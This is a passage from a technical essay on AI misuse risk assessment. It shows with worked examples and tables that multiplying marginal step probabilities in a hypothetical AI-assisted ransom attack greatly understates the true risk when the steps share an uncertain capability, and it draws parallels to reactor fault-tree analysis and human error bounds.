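Suppose each step is impossible below some capability level and succeeds with a fixed probability h above it, and the assessor thinks the system reaches that level with probability q. The marginal probability of a step is q × h, and the true probability of completing all n steps is q × hⁿ. Dividing the second by the first to the nth power, h cancels out:

R = 1 ÷ qⁿ⁻¹.

If q is 0.1 and success is certain above the threshold, the marginal is 0.1 and R for five steps is 10,000, which is the ceiling. If q is 0.2 and each step succeeds half the time above the threshold, the marginal is still 0.1 but R is only 625. The error depends on the probability that the system reaches the threshold, and its reliability above the threshold makes no difference.

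The ransom attack nearly fits this form, since high capability has probability 0.1 and low capability gives each step only a 0.02 chance of success. For four steps, the threshold formula gives an R of 1,000, but the correct value is 440. Low-capability systems almost never complete the attack, but they occasionally succeed at single steps. This raises each marginal from 0.08 to 0.098, which more than doubles the product of the marginals over four steps. A small chance of success below the threshold can therefore reduce R substantially.

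Few real steps are likely to have a response curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single capability level. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the slope of a benchmark's curve reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty, and more variation makes the curve shallower. The same should apply to harm steps. "Gain entry to some company's network" covers easy and hard targets, so its probability rises gradually with capability, while "exploit this particular flaw in this particular program" may go from nearly impossible to nearly certain over a short range.

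### Bell-shaped capability and S-shaped curves

Many assessors would find it more natural to assume that capability follows a bell curve and that each step's probability rises with capability along an S-shaped logistic curve. The calculation is easiest in *logits*. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The spread in the table, s, is the assessor's uncertainty about the step, measured in logits. It equals the standard deviation of capability multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve.

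Some capability scales convert directly to logits. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, rates AI agents on a scale with ten points per logit and defines a task's difficulty as the rating at which an agent passes it half the time. If an assessor's uncertainty about a system's rating on this scale has a standard deviation of ten points, s is 1.

R has no simple formula in this case, but a short calculation approximates it well. When s is 1 and the marginal is 0.1, a system of average capability completes a step with probability 0.071. The table divides capability into levels one standard deviation apart and gives each level its share of the bell curve. Levels below the average contribute almost nothing.

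| Capability | Weight of this level | p | p⁵ | Weight × p⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 | 0.071 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000007 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.00016 | 0.000038 |
| 2 above | 0.054 | 0.36 | 0.0063 | 0.00034 |
| 3 above | 0.0044 | 0.61 | 0.083 | 0.00037 |
| 4 above | 0.00013 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.000046 |

The last column adds up to 0.00079, so the true probability is 79 times the product of the marginals. Levels at least two standard deviations above the average have about 6% of the weight but account for 95% of the true probability. The level at three standard deviations contributes more than the level at two, although it is only one-twelfth as likely.

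Replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve, another common S-shape, raises R from 79 to about 89. The calculation uses the conventional scaling factor of 1.7, which keeps the two curves close everywhere. The spread s matters far more than the choice between these curves. For five steps, R is 5.7 when s is 0.5 and about 900 when s is 2.

R also depends on how hard the steps are for the system. With an s of 1 and five steps that each have a marginal of 0.5, R is only 3.1, because p cannot exceed twice its average. In *FrontierCS 2*, the median task's difficulty is about equal to the strongest agent's rating, so that agent would pass it about half the time. Multiplying would cause little error for a short chain of such tasks. The error would be much larger for tasks about 22 points harder, where a logistic curve with a slope of one logit per ten points gives that agent a probability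 of about 0.1.

### Why the upper tail determines the result for long chains

As a chain gets longer, a growing share of the true probability comes from the most capable systems the assessor considers possible. With Beta(0.5, 4.5), the 1.5% of cases in which p is above 0.5 account for about 63% of the true probability of completing five steps and about 95% for ten steps. The other 98.5% of cases account for most of the marginal probability of each step but little of the probability of completing a long chain.

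The true probability therefore falls more and more slowly with each additional step, while the product of the marginals falls by the same factor every time. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derives the rate for a related problem, in which an AI model tries a task many times and the question is how often every attempt fails. The probability of a chain of failures has the same formula as the probability of a chain of successes. For a Beta distribution and a large n, the average of pⁿ is approximately proportional to

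1 ÷ nᵇ,

where b is the second parameter of the distribution. A function of this kind, in which n is raised to a fixed power, falls much more slowly than 0.1ⁿ. With Beta(0.5, 4.5), extending the chain from 10 steps to 20 reduces the true probability by a factor of about 15, from 0.00018 to 0.000012. The product of the marginals falls by a factor of 10 billion.

Whether the decline follows a power of n depends only on the assessor's beliefs about values of p close to 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for repeated attempts. Across a set of problems, the chance that all k attempts fail declines like 1 ÷ kᵇ if the density of success rates close to zero behaves like the success rate raised to the power b − 1. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds. Swapping success and failure gives the result for a chain of steps,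 with the density near p = 1 in place of the density near zero. The rest of the distribution affects only the constant in front.

If the assessor is certain that p cannot come close to 1, the true probability falls exponentially, but still more slowly than the product. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of pⁿ is then 0.2ⁿ ÷ (n + 1), so the second step divides the true probability by 7.5, and each later step divides it by a smaller factor that approaches 5. Each step divides the product by 10. R is 5.3 for five steps and 93 for ten. The bell-shaped distribution with an s of 0.5 has nearly the same R for five steps, 5.7, but its thin tail above 0.2 raises its R for ten steps to 810.

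Two assessors can agree on both the average and the standard deviation of p and still disagree about R for a long chain. The bell-shaped distribution with an s of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.091. A Beta distribution with the same average and standard deviation therefore has the same R for two steps. For five steps, R is 51 with the Beta distribution and 79 with the bell-shaped one, and for ten steps it is about 115,000 and 490,000 respectively. An assessor who needs only an order of magnitude for a chain of up to five steps can use either distribution, but for ten steps the choice is a substantial assumption about extreme capability.

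Small probabilities of very high capability matter even more if the distribution has no smooth tail. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that p is exactly 0.092 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.9, perhaps because the developer may have made an undetected breakthrough. The marginal is 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.080, which is smaller than in the bell-shaped case. Yet R for five steps is about 590, compared with 79 in the bell-shaped case, because the 1% chance accounts for nearly all of the true probability.

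Lenders face the same problem. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* notes that the number of borrowers who default depends strongly on how their defaults are linked, and that the Gaussian copula, a standard way of linking outcomes through bell-shaped variables, cannot reproduce how extreme outcomes tend to occur together. Using a bell curve for capability is a similar choice. It may be reasonable, but it assigns very little probability to a system far more capable than expected.

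Random sampling can also miss the tail. The NRC slides describe random sampling from each input distribution as the only practical way to carry uncertainty through a large reactor model, and list the sampling of extreme values among its pitfalls. With Beta(0.5, 4.5), an assessor who draws 100 random values of p will get one or two above 0.5 on average, but about a fifth of the time will get none. For a ten-step chain, values above 0.5 account for about 95% of the true answer, so the estimate can be far too low even though the calculation treats capability correctly. The slides recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which covers extreme values better because it divides the distribution into equally likely slices and draws from each one. An assessor with only one uncertain quantity can avoid sampling by adding up levels, as in the bell-shaped example.

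### When R passes 10, 100 and 1,000

With bell-shaped capability, logistic curves and marginals of 0.1, the length at which the error reaches each order of magnitude depends on s:

| Spread in logits (s) | R passes 10 at | R passes 100 at | R passes 1,000 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 steps | 9 steps | 11 steps |
| 1 | 4 steps | 6 steps | 7 steps |
| 2 | 3 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian approach to estimating capability, which gives an uncertainty range with each estimate. An assessor can convert this range into s by multiplying its standard deviation by the slope of the curve.

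Two limits on R do without a particular distribution. Let m be the marginal probability of each step. If the assessor thinks p cannot be higher than some value p_max, the average of pⁿ is at most m × p_maxⁿ⁻¹, so

R ≤ (p_max ÷ m)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the general ceiling on R with p_max in place of 1. In the other direction, suppose the assessor sees a probability q that p is at least t. Those cases alone contribute at least q × tⁿ to the true probability, so

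R ≥ q × (t ÷ m)ⁿ.

The first limit shows when the error can't be large, and the second when it must be. The table applies both to steps with a marginal probability of 0.1, using t = 0.8 for the second.

| Steps | For R to pass | p must be able to exceed | Enough by itself: chance that p is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.32 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 3% |
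| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 100 | 0.17 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.22 | 1 in 1 million |

With five steps, R stays below 10 if the assessor rules out any system that completes a step more than 18% of the time. If the assessor sees a 3% chance of a system that completes each step 80% of the time, R is about 1,000 or more. Between these cases, the assessor has to specify a distribution.

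The limits apply to other marginals too. For five steps at 0.5, the first limit means R is at most 16, and it passes 10 only in extreme cases. For five steps at 0.01, a 0.001% chance that p is at least 0.8 already makes R more than 30,000. The second limit can be close to the exact value. In the ransom attack, which has four steps, q is 0.1, t is 0.8 and m is 0.098. These values give a lower limit of about 440, which matches R to two significant figures.

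## Calculation: how the structure of the tree sets the size of the error

Few real attacks are a single chain of steps. An attacker may have several ways to complete a step, several routes to the same harm, and the option of trying again after a failure. These features can shrink the error from multiplying marginal probabilities, leave it unchanged or reverse it, depending on where they sit in the tree. To isolate their effect, the calculations below keep the beliefs from the ransom attack fixed. Capability is low with probability 0.9 and high with probability 0.1. Each step that depends on capability succeeds with probability 0.02 if capability is low and 0.8 if it is high, so its marginal probability is 0.098. The figures are illustrative.

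Calculating the probability of the top event at each capability level and then averaging over the levels gives the right answer for every tree. Engineers need the same procedure when the probabilities depend on time instead of capability. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) warns that combining the time-averaged probabilities of basic events does not give the time-averaged probability of the top event. Suppose the chance that a valve has failed unnoticed climbs steadily from 0 just after an inspection to 0.02 just before the next one. The average is 0.01, so multiplying the averages for two valves inspected on the same day gives 0.0001. The correct average for both having failed is a third higher, because each valve's chance of having failed is highest at the same time, just before the next inspection.

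### Chains: only the steps that depend on capability count

R is 6.7 for two steps, 54 for three, 440 for four and about 3,600 for five. Each step after the second multiplies the true probability by about 0.8 and the assessor's estimate by 0.098, so R grows roughly eightfold.

Suppose the ransom attack also requires that the company has no usable backup, which has probability 0.3 whatever the AI system can do. The true probability falls from 0.041 to 0.012, and the product of the marginals falls from 0.000092 to 0.000028. Both fall by the same factor, so R is still 440. A step that does not depend on capability makes the harm less likely without changing the relative error.

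A ten-step chain in which only two steps depend on capability has an R of 6.7, while a four-step chain in which all four do has an R of 440. The assessor should be careful in deciding which steps depend on capability. Criminals are probably keener to attack if their tools work well, so even the decision to attack, which looks like a question about motives, may depend on capability.

### Alternative steps: the error reverses

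Positive dependence makes it more likely that all of several events occur, but less likely that at least one does. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with two shapes whose areas are the probabilities of two events, 0.29 and 0.22. The overlap is the probability that both occur, and the total area covered is the probability that at least one does. Any increase in the overlap reduces the total area by the same amount. If the events are independent, the overlap is 0.064 and the total area is 0.446. If the smaller shape lies entirely inside the larger one, the overlap grows to 0.22 and the total area shrinks to 0.29.

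Suppose the attacker has four alternative ways into the network, each with the usual 0.02 or 0.8 chance of success. An assessor who treats them as independent calculates the chance that at least one works as 1 − 0.902⁴, or 0.34. The correct figure is

0.9 × (1 − 0.98⁴) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2⁴) = 0.17.

The assessor's figure is twice as high as it should be, because a highly capable system would probably get in by the first method and a weak one would probably fail at all four.

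The error from an OR gate has a much lower limit than the error from an AND gate. The chance that at least one method works can't be lower than the chance that the most reliable method works, so the true probability is at least 0.098, and the assessor's 0.34 is at most 3.4 times too high. In general, treating alternatives as independent can overstate the probability by no more than a factor equal to the number of alternatives. Treating the steps of a four-step chain with the same marginals as independent can understate the probability by a factor of up to about 1,060.

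Some gates fall between AND and OR, because the harm needs a certain number of steps out of a longer list. An attacker might have four ways to disrupt a company and need any two of them. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues give the formula for two out of three independent events with probability p, which is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The same reasoning extends to four events:

| Steps needed out of four | Treating steps as independent | True probability | True ÷ independent |
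|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an OR gate) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 0.082 | 23 |
| 4 (an AND gate) | 0.000092 | 0.041 | 440 |

The error changes sign between one step and two because the attacker is expected to complete only about 0.4 of the four steps. If each step were likely to succeed, the error would change sign later. For example, suppose three steps all succeed if capability is above some threshold, which has probability 0.9, and all fail otherwise. The chance of completing at least two is 0.9, but the formula for independent events gives 0.97, so it still overstates the chance at two steps.

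### Several routes to the same harm

A tree with several routes contains both kinds of error. Suppose there are two separate routes to the files, each with four steps of its own. A standard calculation multiplies the marginals within each route to get 0.000092, then adds the two routes to get 0.00018. The correct probability is 0.065:

0.1 × (1 − (1 − 0.41)²) = 0.065,

plus a negligible contribution from low capability. The estimate is about 350 times too low, compared with 440 times for one route. Treating the routes as independent does push the estimate up, but only slightly. Starting from the correct probability for each route, 0.041, and treating the two as independent would give 0.080, which is 23% too high.

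The original tree for the ransom attack has two routes that share three of their four steps and differ only in how the attacker gets into the network, by a stolen password or a software flaw. If each way in succeeds with probability 0.02 or 0.8, the correct probability is 0.049. Treating all five basic events as independent gives 0.00018, about 280 times too low.

Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, prove a result that covers both errors. They call a set of random quantities *associated* if any two nondecreasing functions of those quantities have a covariance of at least zero. Independent quantities are always associated, and so are nondecreasing functions of associated quantities.

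This applies to harm steps if we treat capability and the attacker's luck at each step as independent quantities. More of either makes success at a step more likely, so the steps are associated, which confirms that R is at least 1 for a chain. The probability that all the steps fail is also at least the product of their failure probabilities, so treating alternatives as independent overstates the probability that at least one succeeds.

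Completing a route also becomes more likely as its steps do, so the routes are associated with each other too. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the routes, the probability of the harm is therefore at most

1 − (1 − Q₁) × (1 − Q₂) × …

Jahanian lists this formula among the standard upper limits for a fault tree and calculates each route's Q by multiplying the probabilities of its basic events. When steps depend on a shared capability, the formula is still an upper limit if each Q is correct, but multiplying marginal probabilities makes each Q too low. An engineer who expects the formula to overestimate the risk could get a figure hundreds of times too low.

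Fault trees can represent the shared cause if the analyst draws it in. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) describes independence of basic events as a standard assumption, on the grounds that the gates capture all dependencies. That holds only if the tree includes those gates. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) recommends replacing two dependent events with small trees that share a common node.

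For the ransom attack, the common node is a new basic event, "capability is high", with probability 0.1. Each step can then occur in two ways: it succeeds as it might for any system, with probability 0.02, or capability is high *and* a further event with probability 0.796 occurs. This gives the original step probabilities of 0.02 at low capability and 0.8 at high capability. All the basic events are now independent, and an exact calculation gives 0.041. The tree now has 16 routes to a successful attack instead of one, and adding up their probabilities gives 0.044, which is slightly too high because the routes overlap.

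Alternatively, the analyst can keep the tree unchanged and solve it once for each state of the shared cause. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) uses this method for fault trees that share components, because the trees' results are independent once the states of the shared components are fixed. With two capability levels, the analyst solves the tree twice and averages the results.

### Retries within a step

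An attacker who fails to gain administrator rights can often try again. Suppose the system gets a fixed number of tries at each step, and the tries are independent given capability.

| Tries at each step | Marginal probability of completing a step | True probability of completing all four | Product of the four marginals | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.000092 | 440 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.00054 | 180 |
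| 10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.0049 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

Ten tries reduce R from 440 to 21. A highly capable system is then practically certain to complete each step, and a weak one completes it 18% of the time instead of 2%. R falls because each step becomes more likely overall and because the two systems' chances of completing it become closer in relative terms. With 100 tries, even the weak system usually completes each step, and multiplying the marginals is almost exactly right.

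This assumes that the assessor's marginal probability for each step is correct and already includes retries. If they instead start from 0.098 per try and treat the ten tries as independent, they get 0.64 for each step instead of 0.26. Multiplying four of these gives 0.17, above the true 0.10. Treating tries within a step as independent raises the estimate (the OR error), while treating the steps as independent lowers it (the AND error). With ten tries, the OR error is larger. With three tries, the same method gives 0.005, about 19 times too low.

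Retries probably help less than the table suggests. If a program has no flaw to exploit, the tenth try will fail for the same reason as the first. If ten tries amount to only two or three independent chances, R would remain above 180. Defenders may also notice repeated failures and shut the attacker out.

### Repeated attempts at the whole attack

Suppose the attacker also repeats the entire attack against different companies, making 100 attempts with the same AI system, and that the attempts are independent given capability. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.041 = 4.1, but the chance of at least one success is only about 0.10. About 41 attempts succeed if capability is high and almost certainly none do if it is low, so exactly four successes would be very unlikely.

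An assessor can get the chance of at least one success wrong in two ways. They can multiply marginals to get 0.000092 for a single attempt, or they can use the correct 0.041 but then treat the attempts as independent:

| Attempts | Expected successes | True chance of at least one | Multiplying marginals, then treating attempts as independent | Using 0.041, then treating attempts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
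| 1 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.000092 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.099 | 0.00092 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.0092 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 0.10 | 0.088 | almost 1 |

For 100 attempts, the first method's figure is about 11 times too low and the second's is almost 10 times too high. An assessor who handles capability correctly within an attack can therefore still be badly wrong about a series of attacks, which the same uncertainty about capability also affects.

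With 1,000 attempts, the first method happens to be nearly right, because its two errors almost cancel. Its expected number of successes is still about 440 times too low.

Because successes cluster, early results are very informative. If the first ten attempts all fail, the probability that capability is high drops from 0.1 to about 0.0006, and the chance that the eleventh attempt succeeds from 0.041 to about 0.0002. If the first attempt succeeds, capability is almost certainly high, and each later attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding. Defenders who see one success should expect many more, unless they can stop the attacker from using the system again.

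### One unknown system or many different ones

The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 0.10 only if the same system makes all of them. Suppose instead that 100 attackers each make one attempt, using different systems, and that a tenth of such systems have high capability. If the systems' capabilities are independent, the attempts are too, and the chance of at least one success is 0.985. If ten systems make ten attempts each, the chance is 0.65. The expected number of successes is 4.1 in all three cases.

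The statement "high capability has probability 0.1" can describe either ignorance about one system or real variation between systems. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, call the first kind uncertainty "about the world" and the second "uncertainty in the world". The technical terms are *epistemic* and *aleatory*. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

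For a single attempt, it doesn't matter whether the assessor is unsure how capable a particular system is or unsure which of many systems the attacker has. In both cases the four steps share one capability level, and the chain succeeds with probability 0.041. If a different, randomly chosen attacker carried out each step, the steps would not share a capability level, and multiplying the average step probabilities would be correct. Criminal groups that buy network access from one specialist and ransomware from another may be somewhere in between.

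Most assessments involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited data, so those estimates are uncertain too. In the same way, an assessor may know that attackers vary but not how many of them have highly capable systems. Suppose the share is either 0 or 20%, with equal probability. The marginal probability of high capability is still 0.1, and a random attacker's single attempt still succeeds with probability 0.041. But the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds falls from 0.985 to 0.50.

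Dependence can also come from the events themselves, as when careless staff make a company easy to break into at every stage. In a tree with six basic events, Pedroni and Zio (2013), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Fault Tree Models with Dependent Basic Events*, find that dependence between events and dependence between the assessor's estimates both significantly change the top event's probability. They conclude that dependence between events, where present, is likely to have a much larger effect than dependence between estimates. This need not hold for AI systems, because the assessor's estimates can vary much more. In the ransom attack, shared uncertainty about capability raises the probability from 0.000092 to 0.041. Adding the strongest possible dependence between the events at each capability level could raise it only to 0.098, a further factor of 2.4.

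### Several skills instead of one capability

The ransom attack may draw on more than one skill. Suppose the first two steps depend on skill at deceiving people, the last two depend on skill at programming, and each skill is high with probability 0.1. If the two skills are unrelated, the chain succeeds with probability 0.0041 and R is 45, the square of the R for two steps that share a skill. If every step depended on a separate, unrelated skill, R would be 1.

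Skills are more likely to be partly related. Suppose a system that is good at deception has a 50% chance of also being good at programming, instead of 10%. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.021, and R is about 220. Almost all of the risk comes from systems that are good at both, so R is nearly proportional to the probability of such a system. An assessor who doesn't want to specify a full distribution could start by estimating that probability.

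If the uncertainty about each step's probability is lognormal, there is an exact formula. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of ln pᵢ, and let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between ln pᵢ and ln pⱼ. The logarithm of the product of all the probabilities is the sum of their logarithms. Its variance is the sum of the individual variances plus 2 × ρᵢⱼ × σᵢ × σⱼ for every pair of steps. The average of a lognormal quantity depends on half the variance of its logarithm, and the individual variances cancel when the true probability is divided by the product of the averages. This leaves

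ln R = the sum of ρᵢⱼ × σᵢ × σⱼ over all pairs of steps.

If four steps each have an average probability of about 0.01 and an error factor of 3, σ is 0.67 for each step, and the steps form six pairs.

| How the skills behind the steps are related | Sum of the six correlations | R |
|---|---|---|
| One skill for all four steps | 6 | 14.5 |
| Two skills, two steps each, correlation 0.5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Four skills, every correlation 0.5 | 3 | 3.8 |
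| Two unrelated skills, two steps each | 2 | 2.4 |
| Four unrelated skills | 0 | 1 |

Halving every correlation reduces R to its square root, so an R of 10,000 would still be 100.

The assessor needs to estimate the correlations. Littlewood and Povyakalo study a safety system with two software components and note that people seem to find dependence harder to judge than averages, and usually have little evidence about it. They therefore derive an upper limit on the average of the product that uses only the assessor's separate beliefs about each component. The limit assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two coincide as much as possible. In one of their examples, the assessor is 95% sure that one probability is below 0.00001 and 95% sure that the other is below 0.01, yet the average of the product could be as high as about 0.05.

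The same limit applies to two harm steps. If the assessor is 90% sure that each step's probability is below 0.02, but has no upper limit for the other 10%, the probability that both steps succeed could be as high as about 0.10. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so lowering 0.02 to 0.002 would barely change it. Evidence that a system is probably weak does little to reduce the limit unless it also reduces the assessor's doubt.

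### Splitting a step more finely

An assessor has to decide how many steps to list. For example, "gain administrator rights" could be one step, or it could be split into finding a weakness and exploiting it. This choice changes the product of the marginals, even though the attack, and therefore its true probability, stays the same.

Suppose the assessor divides each of the four steps into two equally hard halves. Each half must succeed with probability 0.14 at low capability and 0.89 at high capability, so that two halves together give the original 0.02 and 0.8. The marginal of a half step is 0.217. Multiplying two of these gives 0.047 instead of 0.098, and multiplying all eight gives 0.0000049. The table continues the division and also shows what happens if the assessor merges steps:

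| Steps in the list | Marginal probability of each | Product of marginals | True probability | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.0041 | 0.041 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.000092 | 0.041 | 440 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.0000049 | 0.041 | 8,400 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.0000015 | 0.041 | 27,000 |
| No limit | close to 1 | 0.0000007 | 0.041 | 59,000 |

The same beliefs about the same attack can give an estimate anywhere from about one in 24 to less than one in a million, depending on the structure of the tree. An expert would have little reason to object to any single marginal probability. In the 16-step list, they are all close to 50%.

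Splitting can never raise the product if both parts become more likely as capability rises, because R for the two parts is then at least 1. As splitting continues, the product approaches the *geometric mean* of the chain's probability, not zero. The geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the capability levels and then exponentiating. It depends heavily on the 90% chance that the attack is nearly impossible, while the ordinary average depends mostly on the 10% chance that the attack is quite likely to succeed.

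The estimate is 0.041 for any number of steps if the assessor fixes the capability level before multiplying, or makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. An assessor who has only marginal probabilities can check for dependence by asking experts how likely two adjacent steps are to both succeed. If their answer is well above the product of the two marginals, the steps are dependent.

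Splitting a step into alternatives raises the estimate instead. Suppose the assessor replaces network entry, which has a marginal probability of 0.098, with four equally good methods that together have the same chance of success as the original step at each capability level. Each method then has a marginal probability of 0.038, and treating the four as independent gives 0.14 for the step. Using more methods raises this figure toward a limit of 0.164, which is 1.7 times the correct one.

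## Observation: the same error in reactor safety and redundant software

Nuclear engineers and software engineers encountered this error decades ago. Both rely on several safeguards not all failing at once, and both found that seemingly separate safeguards can depend on one shared quantity, which makes joint failure more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. Both fields also have failure data to check the theory against, which assessors of AI harm mostly lack.

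### Two valves and one failure rate

Because designers build reactors so that no single fault can damage the core, most routes to a serious accident involve several failures at once. Suppose one route requires two valves of the same type to fail. Valves rarely fail, so an analyst seldom has enough records on either valve alone to estimate its failure probability. Analysts usually pool the records of many similar valves and use one estimate for both. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for both valves.

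Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out the consequence in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Call the unknown failure probability λ. If the valves fail independently at any given λ, both fail with probability λ², and averaging over the analyst's uncertainty gives

E[λ²] = (E[λ])² + Var(λ).

This is the covariance identity for two steps with the same response curve. An analyst who squares the average failure probability leaves out the variance.

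The NRC course slides on reactor risk models credit the 1981 paper and work through an example. Each valve's failure probability is lognormally distributed, with an average of 0.001 and an error factor of 10. Squaring the average gives a 1 in a million chance that two valves both fail. The slides give the correct figure as about 6 in a million, but that appears to be the variance alone. Adding the squared average brings it to about 7 in a million, so R is about 7. With three such valves, the product of the averages would be more than 300 times too low.

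Analysts usually calculate these averages by simulation. On each run, the computer draws a value of λ from its distribution and calculates the probability of an accident. If it draws a separate value for each valve, a high value for one is usually paired with a lower value for the other, and the extremes average out. The slides' remedy is to draw one value per run and use it for every valve that shares the estimate.

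Not all similar components should share a draw. In another example from the slides, four nominally identical components failed in 10 of 100 tests, 1 of 10, 5 of 20 and 10 of 30. An analyst who believes all four have the same true failure probability can pool the tests, which gives 26 failures in 160, and should then use one draw for all four. If the probabilities differ because the components work in unrelated conditions, the analyst should draw them separately, and multiplying the averages is correct. If whole groups differ, for instance because one plant maintains its equipment badly, components in the same group should share a draw.

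As with harm steps, R shrinks as evidence accumulates. For a pair of these components, R is about 1.03 after the 160 pooled tests, but it would be about 1.5 if the only evidence were one failure in ten tests.

### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Reactor analysts call this dependence the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. It comes from what the analyst knows about the valves, so it can exist even if they don't affect each other or share a defect. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, lists it alongside common-cause failure as a challenge to the assumption that basic events are independent. In a common-cause failure, one physical cause, such as contaminated lubricant, disables several components together.

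Analysts can count common-cause failures in records. In an example from the NRC slides, components A and B each run for 50,000 hours, and A fails three times and B twice. One event disables both, so it accounts for two of the five component failures. Shared causes are therefore estimated to make up 40% of each component's failure rate. Over a 24-hour mission, each component fails with probability 0.0012. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1.4 in a million chance that both fail, while the shared cause alone gives about 480 in a million.

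A standard from the American engineering societies ASME and ANS sets the requirements for the state-of-knowledge correlation. According to Choi's summary, analysts working at the standard's middle level must include the correlation when calculating the average frequency of core damage if it is significant. At the highest level, they must carry every uncertainty distribution through the whole model with the correlation included.

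The NRC explains how it interprets these requirements in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. The final version (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) has an appendix on the correlation. According to Choi, who quotes the guidance, analysts at every level must check whether the correlation matters in the significant routes. These are the largest routes that together make up 95% of the core damage frequency, plus any route that contributes more than 1% by itself.

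EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, published its own method in *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). As Choi quotes it, an analyst can either run a full simulation that includes the correlation, or use simple averages if no dominant route contains two events that share an estimate.

Including the correlation usually changes the total very little. Choi cites an earlier EPRI report in which the simulated average and the simple product barely differed for a number of plants. One reason, he says, is that many different kinds of failure contribute to core damage, so correlated pairs account for only a small share of it. The other is that plants add their own records to the pooled data, so fewer components share the same estimate.

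If pairs of identical valves account for 2% of the calculated core damage frequency and the estimate for each pair is too low by a factor of 7, correcting them raises the total by only about 12%, because the rest of the total doesn't change. If capability drives every step of an AI harm chain, the error isn't diluted in this way, so the small effect on reactor totals is weak evidence that the effect on AI risk estimates is small.

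Choi also describes how the error can remain even when the simulation is correct. A large reactor model can have millions of routes, so the software drops those whose simple product falls below a cutoff frequency, and a later simulation can't correct the frequency of a route that is no longer in the model. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.01 times a year, and core damage then requires three valves of the type in the NRC example to fail. The product is 1 in 100 billion per year. With a cutoff of 1 in 10 billion, the software drops the route, although its true frequency is more than 30 times the cutoff.

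Dropped routes can add up. As the NRC slides show, 10,000 routes that each have a frequency of 1 in a billion per year have a combined frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the NRC's goal for significant core damage.

AI risk assessors can make the same mistake when they choose which scenarios to study. An assessor who discards every scenario whose marginals multiply to less than 1 in 1,000 would discard the ransom attack, despite its true probability of 0.041, without asking how its steps depend on each other.

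### Minimum values for combined human errors

Analysts also multiply probabilities when reactor operators could make several mistakes in one accident. One method in the slides starts from 0.01 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.001 for a wrong action, before adjusting for conditions such as stress and available time. If the errors are independent, a sequence with one wrong diagnosis and three wrong actions has a probability of 1 in 100 billion, a figure that few people who have worked with operating crews would believe.

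The NRC's guidance on human reliability therefore suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in one sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The reasoning, quoted by Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, is that analysts can't rule out dependent failures they don't usually model, even something as random as a heart attack. Later guidance sometimes relaxes this floor to 1 in a million. Presley and colleagues think the floor may have been meant as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but analysts have often treated it as an absolute limit.

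They give three reasons for the practice. A sequence with an unrealistically low probability can fall below the software's cutoff, so reviewers never see it. Analysts vary greatly in how well they handle dependence. The methods also omit some influences on a crew, such as a poor safety culture or a sudden illness. Presley and colleagues add that splitting a task into too many parts can produce unreasonably low values, as it does when an assessor splits a harm step.

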